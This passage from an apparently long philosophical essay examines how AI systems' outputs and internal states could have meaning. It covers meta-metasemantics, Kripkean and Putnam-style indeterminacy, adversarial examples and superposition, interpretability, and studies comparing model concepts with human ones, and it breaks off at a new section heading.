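For such cases, Cappelen and Dever ask a further question. If a causal chain determines what "Aristotle" refers to, why does the chain do this rather than the descriptions speakers associate with the name? Meta-metasemantics is the attempt to answer questions of this kind. One possible answer is that people use names to pass on information about distant things they know only imperfectly. Names serve this purpose better if their reference follows the chain, because people with mistaken beliefs can then still exchange information about the same man. The principle of knowledge maximization, which Cappelen and Dever applied to SmartCredit, is another answer to such questions.

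Other philosophers want a further level for a different reason. Putnam argued that many systematically different assignments of reference fit everything speakers accept, and Theodore Sider concluded that something above metasemantics has to select the correct one. In *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, Kawczyński (2026) proposes four tests for a theory at this level. The theory must remove this indeterminacy, and it should also rest on facts outside language, help us compare metasemantic theories, and allow different theories for different parts of language.

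Kawczyński applies the tests to two theories. On Lewis's theory of reference magnetism, the correct interpretation favours natural properties, which mark real similarities and figure in the basic laws of science. On Millikan's biosemantics, meaning depends on functions that evolution has produced. He gives biosemantics a slight advantage, mainly because evolution is better understood than naturalness.

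The order may be different for machines. Kawczyński notes that critics object that biosemantics has trouble with computers, which natural selection did not produce. Magnetism avoids this problem, since a property is equally natural no matter what refers to it. But magnetism can't settle the argument between Alex and Beth. It helps us choose between interpretations of something that already has content, and Alex could always find the most natural interpretation of his crystals. We need to know what contents are for before we can rule out that the rock has any.

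### The Economic AI

Cappelen and Dever show how that question could help with their imaginary system for guiding the world economy. Suppose that one of the system's outputs is the string "K7". Nobody programmed a meaning for it, and it resembles no word.

The proposed contents are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. For example, in a game where a central bank can raise, hold or cut its interest rate, the content of "K7" might be the distribution that gives raising a probability of 0.6, holding 0.3 and cutting 0.1.

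Two sets of facts would connect the output with this distribution. First, the system plays simulated games, internally and with other game-playing systems, and "K7" might be what it prints when its play settles into those proportions. Second, major stock indices typically react to "K7" in a certain way. Philosophers don't usually cite facts of either kind to explain what human words mean.

Even if these facts link "K7" to the distribution, "K7" may not mean the distribution. The height of the tide varies regularly with the position of the moon, but a high tide isn't a statement about the moon.

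Cappelen and Dever point out that we use contents to assess whether a person's action was reasonable and whether the person was right to move from one belief to another. The Economic AI doesn't act or change its mind as people do, but given its design, we can assess how well it guides the economy and how well it reorganises itself to spot opportunities for doing so. If these assessments make the most sense when we treat "K7" as standing for the distribution, then the distribution plays the same role for the system that contents play for us. This is why Cappelen and Dever call it a content and call the facts about games and stock indices a metasemantics.

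Whether this succeeds depends on how much the distribution adds to the assessments. Officials could judge the system by growth and unemployment alone, just as they could judge a dam by the floods it prevents. But nobody thinks a dam represents anything. The distribution becomes useful when something goes wrong inside the system. Suppose its simulations supported raising the rate with a probability of only 0.2, and it printed "K7" anyway. Someone who knew what "K7" stood for could identify the faulty step, and a dam has no such steps. So the system's internal transitions are better evidence of content than its success in guiding the economy.

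The content of "K7" is also less alien than the example's description suggests, and much less strange than the facts that give "K7" that content. Any game theorist could write down the distribution for "K7", and people could learn to read the system's outputs from a table.

### Shared ways of life and further levels

This method works only if contents play a similar enough role for the machine and for us. Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, and Cappelen and Dever take him to mean that its form of life is too different from ours. In their own version, the role of contents depends on the contingent facts that people perceive things, keep track of particular objects, exchange information, and act on evidence. Creatures that did none of this might have no use for anything like our contents.

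Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about lions, which resemble us in many of these ways. Pets are closer still, since they also share some of our social life. The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, a living thing with no obvious goals or states that track the world, is at the other extreme. AI systems are hard to place on this scale. Unlike lions, they plausibly lack desires, fears and direct control of a body. But engineers built them to do things that people do, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or recognising stop signs, and their networks are somewhat similar in structure to brains. Cappelen and Dever therefore hope to find familiar roles for the systems' contents. For instance, if machines can't have knowledge, perhaps knowledge is the human form of a more general way of keeping track of evidence.

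If we can't find such a role, Cappelen and Dever suggest going up another level. Suppose contents are whatever explains action and the handling of evidence, and some machine has nothing like either. We could then ask what purpose these serve and look for something in the machine that serves the same purpose. They see no limit in principle to how far up we might have to go, though they call this "a dizzying thought" and don't develop the higher levels.

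But Alex could do the same for his rock. If Beth points out that the crystals play none of the roles that contents play for people, he can say that rocks have roles of their own and that the justification lies one level higher. Cappelen and Dever allow that we might eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to some system. But if failure at one level is always a reason to try the next, we need some other reason to stop, and they don't give one.

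### Eklund's alternative

Eklund thinks the levels themselves are a mistake. If certain facts make the words of a language mean what they do, we can ask what makes those facts do so, then what makes *that* the case, and so on. Cappelen and Dever noticed this in their 2021 book and wrote that they "endorse this endless hierarchy of theorizing", adding only that human beings can't follow it very far. Eklund replies that the problem goes beyond this practical limit. Cappelen and Dever define metasemantics as an account of what determines meaning, so an endless series of levels implies an endless chain of determination, in which every link depends on another. Many philosophers think such chains are impossible, and even someone who accepts them elsewhere may doubt that the meaning of "Aristotle" depends on one.

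Eklund's alternative is a single general metasemantics that covers every expression of every possible language. More specific theories would describe special cases, such as names in English or the labels of a credit-scoring system. The general theory would entail these specific theories without making them true. All mammals have lungs, so all whales do, but the general fact about mammals isn't what gives whales their lungs. Eklund suggests that knowledge maximization could be a general principle of this sort, and that it seems to belong to a higher level only because one can derive narrower principles from it.

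Cappelen and Dever had considered a similar idea in a note, that a single theory might include one clause for names with a certain causal history and another for connectives with a certain role in inference. They doubted that much beyond terminology was at stake, and warned that an overly general theory can hide important differences between cases. The warning is fair if the general theory is only a list, because Alex could then add a clause about quartz. The pet rock is therefore a problem for both sides. A supporter of Eklund's view would have to say what the clauses have in common, and the purpose of contents is an obvious place to look.

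The two views may also be closer than they seem. Cappelen and Dever say that meta-metasemantics could either explain why certain facts determine meaning or add conditions that the original explanation left out, and they remain neutral between these readings. Only the first reading produces a chain of determination. On the second, each further level makes the original explanation more complete, and the result is hard to distinguish from a general theory.

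### Swampman, and the case of a real model

Eklund also doubts that we need AI to see that theories of human meaning are too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that comes into existence by a fluke and has no evolutionary history. A theory that says thoughts need an evolutionary history to have content implies that Swampman has no contentful thoughts, which many people find hard to accept. The theory might be right about actual humans and still be wrong as a general theory, because a general theory has to hold in every possible case, even one that isn't real.

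Eklund even considers Swampman a better example than AI. Swampman is so similar to us that he seems to think, whereas a sceptic can say that we attribute contents to machines only because it is convenient. A defender of the evolutionary theory could still deny that Swampman thinks anything.

Swampman is also a problem for Eklund's own suggestion that externalism might be necessary. If Swampman has contentful thoughts from his first moment, they don't depend on any past relation to the environment. He has never seen water, and no chain of uses connects his word "Aristotle" to Aristotle. Perhaps his present surroundings, or what he is disposed to do in them, are enough to give his thoughts content. Otherwise, we must deny either that Swampman has such thoughts or that externalism is necessary.

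The corresponding case for a language model is a set of weights produced by accident, say through random disk errors, that exactly matches a trained model's. A model with these weights would print "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" just as the trained model does. If the sentence gets its meaning only from the training text, the accidental model's sentence means nothing. If the meaning depends on how people can use and assess the system, the sentence could mean the same as the trained model's. A general theory would have to choose between these answers or explain how both kinds of fact contribute.

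Actual chatbots have less need for an alien metasemantics, because their weights come from human text. A general theory could include the principle that when a word is produced because of how a community uses it, it normally keeps the meaning it has in that community. This would cover both Luke's message about Peano and a model's sentence about Peano, without adding a further level.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs lack meaning because the model lacks the required intentions. Their main cases involve human speakers, so this requirement might be contingent and hold only for human language. That possibility weakens their argument, but anyone who relies on it has to identify something that plays the role of intentions in a model and show that it can explain why an output has one content and not another.

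Cappelen and Dever may now have less reason to appeal to alien facts. Much of their 2024 case depended on the idea that AI systems lack beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue instead that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. If it is, theories like Grice's might apply to it with little change.

No linguistic convention covers a model's internal states, such as patterns of activations, and Grindrod separates theories of what gives words their meaning from theories of what gives mental states theirs. A useful question about a pattern, which Cappelen and Dever asked about the Economic AI, is whether assigning it a content helps explain what the model does next and where it goes wrong. This can be a test within a general theory, and it doesn't require an endless series of levels. However, a pattern could pass the test without settling which content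 to assign, if a human concept and a less familiar one explained the model's behaviour equally well.

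## How the same usage can fit a human concept and a non-human one

A human concept and a less familiar one can explain the same behaviour because people and machines apply a word to a limited number of cases, and many different concepts sort those cases in the same way. Philosophers first noticed this problem in human speech.

### Rabbits, sums and cherries

In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker calls out "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, and the word might apply to those instead. Pointing doesn't help, since pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part of one. The linguist could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker agrees, the word seems to apply to the whole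 animal. But the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs with", and then the speaker would agree even if "gavagai" applied to parts. Quine thought that no evidence could decide between such translations, and that there was no further fact about which was correct.

Kripke's example concerns arithmetic. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has only ever added small numbers works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" for another function, quaddition, or "quus" for short:

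x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done fits both functions, since 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. If the person meant quus by "plus", the answer to 68 plus 57 that agrees with their past usage would be 5. One reply is that the person would have answered 125 all along if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what they would answer doesn't always show what their words mean.

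Putnam's argument changes the meanings of many words at once. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Tibbles, a dog called Rover and a cherry. Rover chases Tibbles. Now let "Tibbles" name the cherry, let "cat" apply to cherries, and let "chases" relate Rover to the cherry. "Tibbles is a cat" and "Rover chases Tibbles" are still true, and "Rover is a cat" is still false. This works for any rearrangement π of the objects in a world. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x), so every sentence keeps its truth value. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate, and used the argument to embarrass metaphysical realists, who hold that words refer to a world whose nature does not depend on how anyone describes it.

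These arguments have different consequences for someone who relies on a machine. Putnam later showed that one can choose the new meanings so that each sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. A doctor who relied on a machine with such meanings would never be misled by them, because its sentences would have the truth conditions she expected. Plus and quus, however, give different answers to some questions that haven't been asked yet, so a person who mistakes one for the other will sooner or later be misled.

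### A rival to "malignant"

Imagine a network that labels images of tumours "malignant" or "benign". Suppose that it actually follows a rival concept, which agrees with malignancy except on 1 in every 10,000 images of the kind the hospital uses for testing. If the hospital picks n test images at random, the probability that none of them reveals the difference is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

Even a test of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing no image on which the two concepts disagree. The hospital needs about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

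A test can include such an image without anyone recognising it. If the network also makes ordinary mistakes on 1% of images, a test of 30,000 will produce about 300 ordinary mistakes and about three disagreements that come from the rival concept. A pathologist reviewing them all would have no obvious reason to treat those three differently.

The calculation also assumes that later images resemble the test images. Suppose the two concepts differ only when a surgeon has marked the skin with ink. Ink appears in 1 in 10,000 test images, but a new clinic marks the skin of 1 in 20 patients. The network's classification will differ from "malignant" for about 50 of the clinic's first 1,000 patients. If no test images had contained ink, the hospital could have tested a million of them without finding the problem.

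Engineers can run a network on any image they like and find out exactly what it would answer, which no one can do with Kripke's speaker. But Kripke's objection about mistakes still applies. The engineers may know that the network labels a benign tumour "malignant" when there is ink nearby, and still not know whether the label means malignant and is wrong, or expresses the rival concept and is correct.

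Cappelen and Dever describe a similar case in their book, a system called StopSignDetector that blinks when someone shows it a photograph of a stop sign. They write that we can safely claim only that it responds to some very complicated structural property of photographs, which they call S and which perhaps no human mind could grasp. They note that two networks with the same training data can sort new photographs differently, and they take this to show that the networks respond to different properties. They conclude that training gives us no good reason to expect S and stop signs to keep occurring in the same photographs.

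That conclusion is too strong. If a network agrees with human judges on 30,000 randomly chosen photographs, it would be surprising if it disagreed with them on more than about 1 in 10,000 others from the same source. The agreement is good evidence about similar photographs, but not about photographs of a different kind, and it doesn't settle whether the network's output is about S or stop signs.

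### What could favour the human concept

David Lewis answered Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) with reference magnetism, a theory that favours interpretations that assign natural properties. On his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. Malignancy is far from fundamental, but "malignant, or benign and near an ink mark" takes longer to define, so the theory favours malignancy.

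But the principle does not give priority to human categories. Suppose the network's label fits two properties equally well: malignancy as pathologists define it, and an unidentified fault in how cells repair their DNA. If the fault is the more natural property, the label refers to it. Naturalness therefore rules out patched-together rivals, but it could also favour a non-human concept that describes nature better than ours does.

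Deference to public usage favours human categories, even untidy ones. If the network's word means whatever doctors mean by "malignant", the rival ink-mark meaning is wrong. Kripke's sceptic can raise the same doubt about doctors, who have also examined only a finite number of tumours. Even if he is right, the network's word would still mean whatever theirs does. But deference applies only to public words, so it doesn't settle what the activations behind the word represent.

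A learner's preference for simple rules affects which rule a network learns, though it doesn't determine what a label means. As *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts, Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights and checked which functions of yes-or-no inputs they computed. The networks strongly favoured simple functions, which would almost never appear if all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven such inputs were equally likely. A related paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), describes this bias in its title. Because regularities in real data tend to be simple too, the bias helps networks give correct answers to new cases.

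A preference of this kind makes quus an unlikely thing to learn, since it needs an extra clause that no past example supports. But what counts as simple depends on the language in which one writes the rule. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

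|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Changing the language therefore changes an object's complexity by at most c. That change matters little for very complex objects, but two rival concepts may differ in complexity by less than c. Suppose the human concept takes 2,000 bits in one language and its rival takes 2,100. If c is 500, the rival could be shorter in the other language, much as "grue" is simpler than "green" for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen".

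A network's architecture acts somewhat like such a language, because it makes some patterns easy to compute and others hard. Hu suggests that people can teach each other a concept such as "avocado" with a few examples because they have had similar experiences and divided them up in similar ways. An image classifier has only arrays of pixel values. A faint texture spread over a whole image may be a simple pattern for the network, even if no person would notice it.

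### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

Simple rules can also be the wrong ones. Suppose dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them. A network trained on their photographs can do well by detecting rulers, which is much easier than detecting malignancy. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It shows that a network can test well while using the wrong concept, but the wrong concept here is a human one, and doctors would easily understand the mistake once it was pointed out.

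Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a famous case, researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see, and a network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such networks had memorised random noise in their training data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the networks were using real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every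 image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. For example, a faint texture might have an average of 0.3 on ordinary photographs and −0.2 after the worst invisible changes.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a standard network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although people still saw a dog. A new network trained on these photographs did well on ordinary ones with correct labels. It could hardly have learned what cats look like from pictures that people see as dogs, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

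*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this result with Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Quine had suggested that people generalise from "green" and not from "grue" because evolution equipped them to notice similarities that helped their ancestors. Buckner points out that this doesn't show other predicates are useless for prediction, and that a network might start from different similarities. Birds with an extra type of colour receptor see real markings on surfaces that look uniformly dark to us.

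Buckner also warns that a useful pattern may be an artefact of the method that detects it. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the lights were, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. He recommends checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether people can use it to change things as well as predict them. For instance, if a pattern in protein data helped chemists make a protein fold in a chosen way, it would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

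Even if the patterns are real, they may still fit human concepts. The definition of a non-robust feature covers only how easily small changes can reverse it. People might be unable to see a faint texture yet still describe it exactly, as they do ultraviolet light. Buckner cites two further results that make the gap between people and networks look smaller. Elsayed and colleagues made altered images that fooled people who saw them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which labels a network had given to adversarial images, and for most of the images they did better than chance.

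*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examined the features from the 2019 account across different kinds of training, much as Buckner had recommended, and disputed that they are real. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features unrelated to gibbons each overlap with the gibbon direction by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the gibbon reading rises by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

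In small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In a realistic image classifier, they could show only the second effect, and only indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a simple network from the directions of its features. A standard search procedure found nearly the same attacks, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. As the feature directions in two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though it isn't the only possible cause.

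On this explanation, a network could have only familiar features and still mistake a panda for a gibbon, because those features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis think this can also explain the experiment with mislabelled photographs, since the alterations would contain combinations of features that the network uses. The two accounts may also be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that training on attacked inputs made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi designed those features to be 30 times weaker, so this is slight evidence about real images.

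Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, argue that there are two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more networks the same way as the one under attack, but from different random weights. If an alteration to an image also changes the answers of these four, it has probably altered a pattern in the data. If it fools only the original network, it has exploited a blind spot, which they call a bug. When they applied the small rotations, crops and colour shifts they had used in training, images designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. Many of the weakest attacks exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly changed patterns that the networks shared.

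Crawford and colleagues note that networks with different starting weights often learn very similar boundaries between classes. So two detectors like StopSignDetector, trained on the same data, may differ less than Cappelen and Dever suggest, though they could still agree on a property other than being a stop sign.

### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretationists ask which beliefs, desires and meanings make the best sense of a whole system, rather than assigning contents to one word or pattern at a time. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about the subject and works out from these what the subject believes, wants and means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes a version for machines, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations and training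 history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings.

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows the log to contain "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have. Other philosophers, including Goldstein and Levinstein, and Lederman and Mahowald, have used interpretationism to examine whether language models have beliefs at all.

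Experiments on networks already provide some of the evidence an interpreter would need. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found activity patterns that matched the positions of the pieces. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square to match a white piece, the network's moves changed accordingly. This makes a good case that the pattern has a familiar content, because it tracks the piece and guides the next move, as a belief about the piece would.

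Researchers can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it will then advise tourists to fly to Rome to see the tower. But as Chalmers reports, when the edited model is prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions. An interpreter could say that the model has this belief but often fails to use it, or could assign the model a narrower content that concerns only what to write after the tower's name. The narrower content fits the behaviour better, but it doesn't explain the travel advice as well.

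Whether an interpreter can attribute a non-human concept depends on what "best sense" means. An interpreter who follows Davidson assumes that the subject is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, which favours concepts the interpreter already has. One who follows Lewis can also appeal to naturalness, which favours simplicity over familiarity. In Robert Williams's 2019 version, the subject's evolutionary functions help fix the content of its perception, and the best interpretation of its beliefs makes them reasonable given what it perceives. Someone who has seen only green emeralds would be unreasonable to conclude that all emeralds are grue, so we should interpret them as believing that emeralds are green. But it isn't clear what would be unreasonable for a network whose only evidence is pixel values. If a faint texture has predicted the right label in millions of images, relying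 on it seems reasonable.

Suppose the tumour classifier sometimes labels a tumour "malignant" when pathologists call it benign, but changes its answer if someone rotates the image by one degree, and otherwise identical networks trained from different starting weights never make the same error. The simplest interpretation is that the classifier tracks malignancy and sometimes gets it wrong. Now suppose instead that many different networks flag the same "benign" tumours, that their answers survive rotation, and that patients with those tumours fall ill more often than other patients with benign ones. Treating all these cases as mistakes would hide a regularity that explains both the networks' behaviour and what happens to the patients. An interpreter would have good reason to say that the networks' internal states represent something other than malignancy, even if the word "malignant" in their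 output still means what doctors mean by it.

Such a result would be awkward to record. Lewis's format for Karl's beliefs identifies each one by a sentence in Karl's language or ours. Chalmers thinks we should also allow for propositions that neither language can express, and that these may need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. A thought logger could mark the new concept with an invented symbol whenever it became active, and a pathologist could then collect the tumours that triggered it and try to work out what they had in common.

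## How closely the concepts inside models match human concepts

The pathologist who collects the tumours that trigger an invented symbol is trying to work out by hand what a network's internal state tracks. Researchers also have more systematic ways to compare models' concepts with people's. The results depend a good deal on the method, and no method measures content directly.

### What each method measures

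Some experiments test judgements of similarity by asking which of three objects, such as a grapefruit, a lemon and a faucet, is the odd one out. A program can use many such answers to give each object a list of numbers, with similar lists for objects that people treat as similar. People's answers about THINGS, a large database of object concepts, have produced a list of 66 numbers for each object. A model can answer the same questions, but different answers wouldn't necessarily show that its concepts differ from ours, since a chemist and a wine merchant may group liquids differently and still mean the same thing by "water".

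Other experiments use property listing, in which people say what comes to mind when they hear a word. On hearing "justice", a judge may think of a courtroom and a refugee may think of a border. They can still disagree about whether a verdict was just, because they mean the same thing by the word. Property listing therefore measures associations, which may differ even when the meaning is the same.

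Researchers can also look inside a model. They can record its activations for many items and check which items lie close together. Or they can extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where most of the numbers f are zero.

Someone then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and labels it, for example as "legal language". As with "malignant", a different label may fit the same examples equally well.

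The shape of a representation doesn't settle its content either. As Pierucci and colleagues recount, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which plays a part in the models' arithmetic with days. A circle is useful for this because one can add angles with two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

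Suppose Monday is at 0° on a circle and each later day is another 51.4° round, a seventh of a full turn. Friday is then at 205.7°, and five days correspond to 257.1°. Their sum is 462.9° (allowing for rounding), which is one full turn plus 102.9°, so five days after Friday is Wednesday. This is called modular addition, because the count starts again after seven. The method is unusual, since people don't work out days of the week by multiplying sines and cosines, but the content of the result is ordinary. The same circle of seven points could stand for the notes of a scale, so someone who knew only its shape could not tell what it represented.

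### Associations and ratings

The largest gap between models and people appears in a property-listing experiment. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two studies of abstract words with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They tested whether models connect words like "justice" to the same kinds of experience as people do.

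In the first study, each model read 293 abstract nouns and listed four properties or situations for each. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, internal states and emotion, social life, and verbal association. If one of a model's four answers for "justice" was an emotion, the word's emotion score was 0.25. Chlapanis and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs and calculated how closely they rose and fell with people's scores from word to word. This correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if there is no linear relation. The researchers did the same in a second study with 236 other abstract words and different categories.

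They then repeated a third study, in which people had rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including how strongly they related each noun to colour, emotion or morality.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| List properties, first study | 0.37 | about 0.97 |
| List properties, second study | 0.33 | about 0.91 |
| Rate words on given scales | 0.76 | about 0.89 |

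When listing properties, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Larger models did not do reliably better. Models from different companies also agreed with one another much more than with people. Chlapanis and colleagues think this is a natural result of training systems to predict words from other words, and doubt that more training on text will close the gap.

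Some of the gap may come from the design of the studies. The first study used German words, which the models read in English translation, but the second study used other words and gave nearly the same result. The human figures also come from comparing the averages of two groups, and a single person's answers would match a group's average less closely. Using a model to sort the answers seems to matter little. When people re-sorted the answers of three models, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

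A model that rarely mentions emotions when it lists a word's properties can still rate fairly well how emotional the word is, and larger models did better at this rating task. This suggests that the models have much of the information but, unlike people, rarely mention it unprompted. The gap is therefore weak evidence that "justice" means something different in a model's sentences.

Models are less like people on concepts tied to the senses. In 2025, Xu and colleagues compared models with two large collections of human word ratings. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, the models came close to people on scales unrelated to sensation or movement but did worse on sensory and motor scales. Also that year, Wang and colleagues found gaps in nine models for abstract concepts, bodily experience, and emotional and social meaning, though the gaps were smaller in larger models.

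A model's answers can also understate what its activations contain. Chlapanis and colleagues searched two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 for relevant features. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Even the sensory scales, on which the models' own ratings were poor, had such features. The smaller model listed 14.7% more social properties when the researchers held a "social" feature at a high value. But some of these features also responded to words outside their category, so they may track something broader than their human labels suggest.

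### Consistent answers that follow an unknown pattern

Experimenters often treat consistent answers as evidence that a model is doing the task they set. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) tests this assumption with concepts from THINGS and a signalling game. One player knows a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must help a partner pick it out from 100 possible pairs. The player can send only one of six phrases about size.

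A player can sensibly choose either the description that fits best or the one that is most informative to the partner. For the grapefruit and faucet, "about the size of a football" fits best, at 1.00, but 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool are in that size range. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well, at 0.58, but is more informative because only 231 objects are in its range. Huynh used human size ratings to calculate average scores on a scale where the most informative choice scores 1. Choosing the best-fitting description scores 0.691, and choosing at random scores 0.459.

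Huynh tested seven models under three scoring rules. In all 21 combinations, the model's choice of phrase depended on which objects it was shown, even when the phrases appeared in a different order. Yet the average scores ranged only from 0.463 to 0.670, and in eight combinations Huynh could not distinguish them from random choice. In five, the chosen phrases described the objects worse than random ones would have. How strongly a model responded to the objects correlated only weakly (0.30) with how far its score was from random.

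So something about the objects was guiding the models, and in many cases it was neither of the things the game was designed to measure. Huynh does not know what it was. It could be a pattern without a human name, or just a link between certain nouns and certain phrases in the training text. All seven models were small (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), and Huynh has not yet collected results from people, so the experiment can't show that models and people have different concepts of size. It does show that a consistent response doesn't prove a model is using the concept the experimenter has in mind.

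### Whether models are converging

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards one shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text would arrange dogs, foxes and teapots in much the same way, with dogs closer to foxes than to teapots. Such agreement might mean that the models have found the real structure of the world, which people also know.

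Their evidence came from comparing neighbours. Take an item x and find the k items whose activations lie closest to it in model A, then do the same in model B. If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are these two groups, the overlap for x is

|N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k,

and the score is the average over all items. If "dog" has ten nearest neighbours in each model and six are the same, its overlap is 0.6. With 1,000 items, two unrelated arrangements would have an average overlap of about 0.01.

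Other measures compare the whole table of similarities between items, and these are more likely to give misleading scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise just because networks get wider or deeper. For example, random vectors with very many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two very wide networks with random activations can have nearly identical tables even though neither has learned anything.

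To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one of the two models, so that its activations for "dog" might be paired with the other model's activations for "teapot". They recalculated the score for many such shuffles and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffles produced. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. Image models and text models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are neighbours.

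*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that this comparison mixes the difference between local and global structure with a difference in how distance is treated. The local measure used only which items were closer than others, while the global measures also depended on numerical distances. When these differences are separated, models agree on relations between items across the whole arrangement as well as locally, and this agreement generally grows with the models' capacity. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the competing criteria in a lattice, ordered by strictness. In their analysis, the Platonic hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the least strict criteria.

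Even complete convergence would not show that people understand what the models have converged on. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained systems could arrive at the same distinction even if no human description of it is adequate. The property-listing results and the altered photographs that fool several image classifiers at once both show that models can agree with one another and differ from people. Convergence is some evidence that a representation isn't an accident of one training run. But if every model learns from similar text by predicting the next word, the shared structure may come from the text or the training method and be weak evidence about the world.

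### How much of an internal state fits into words

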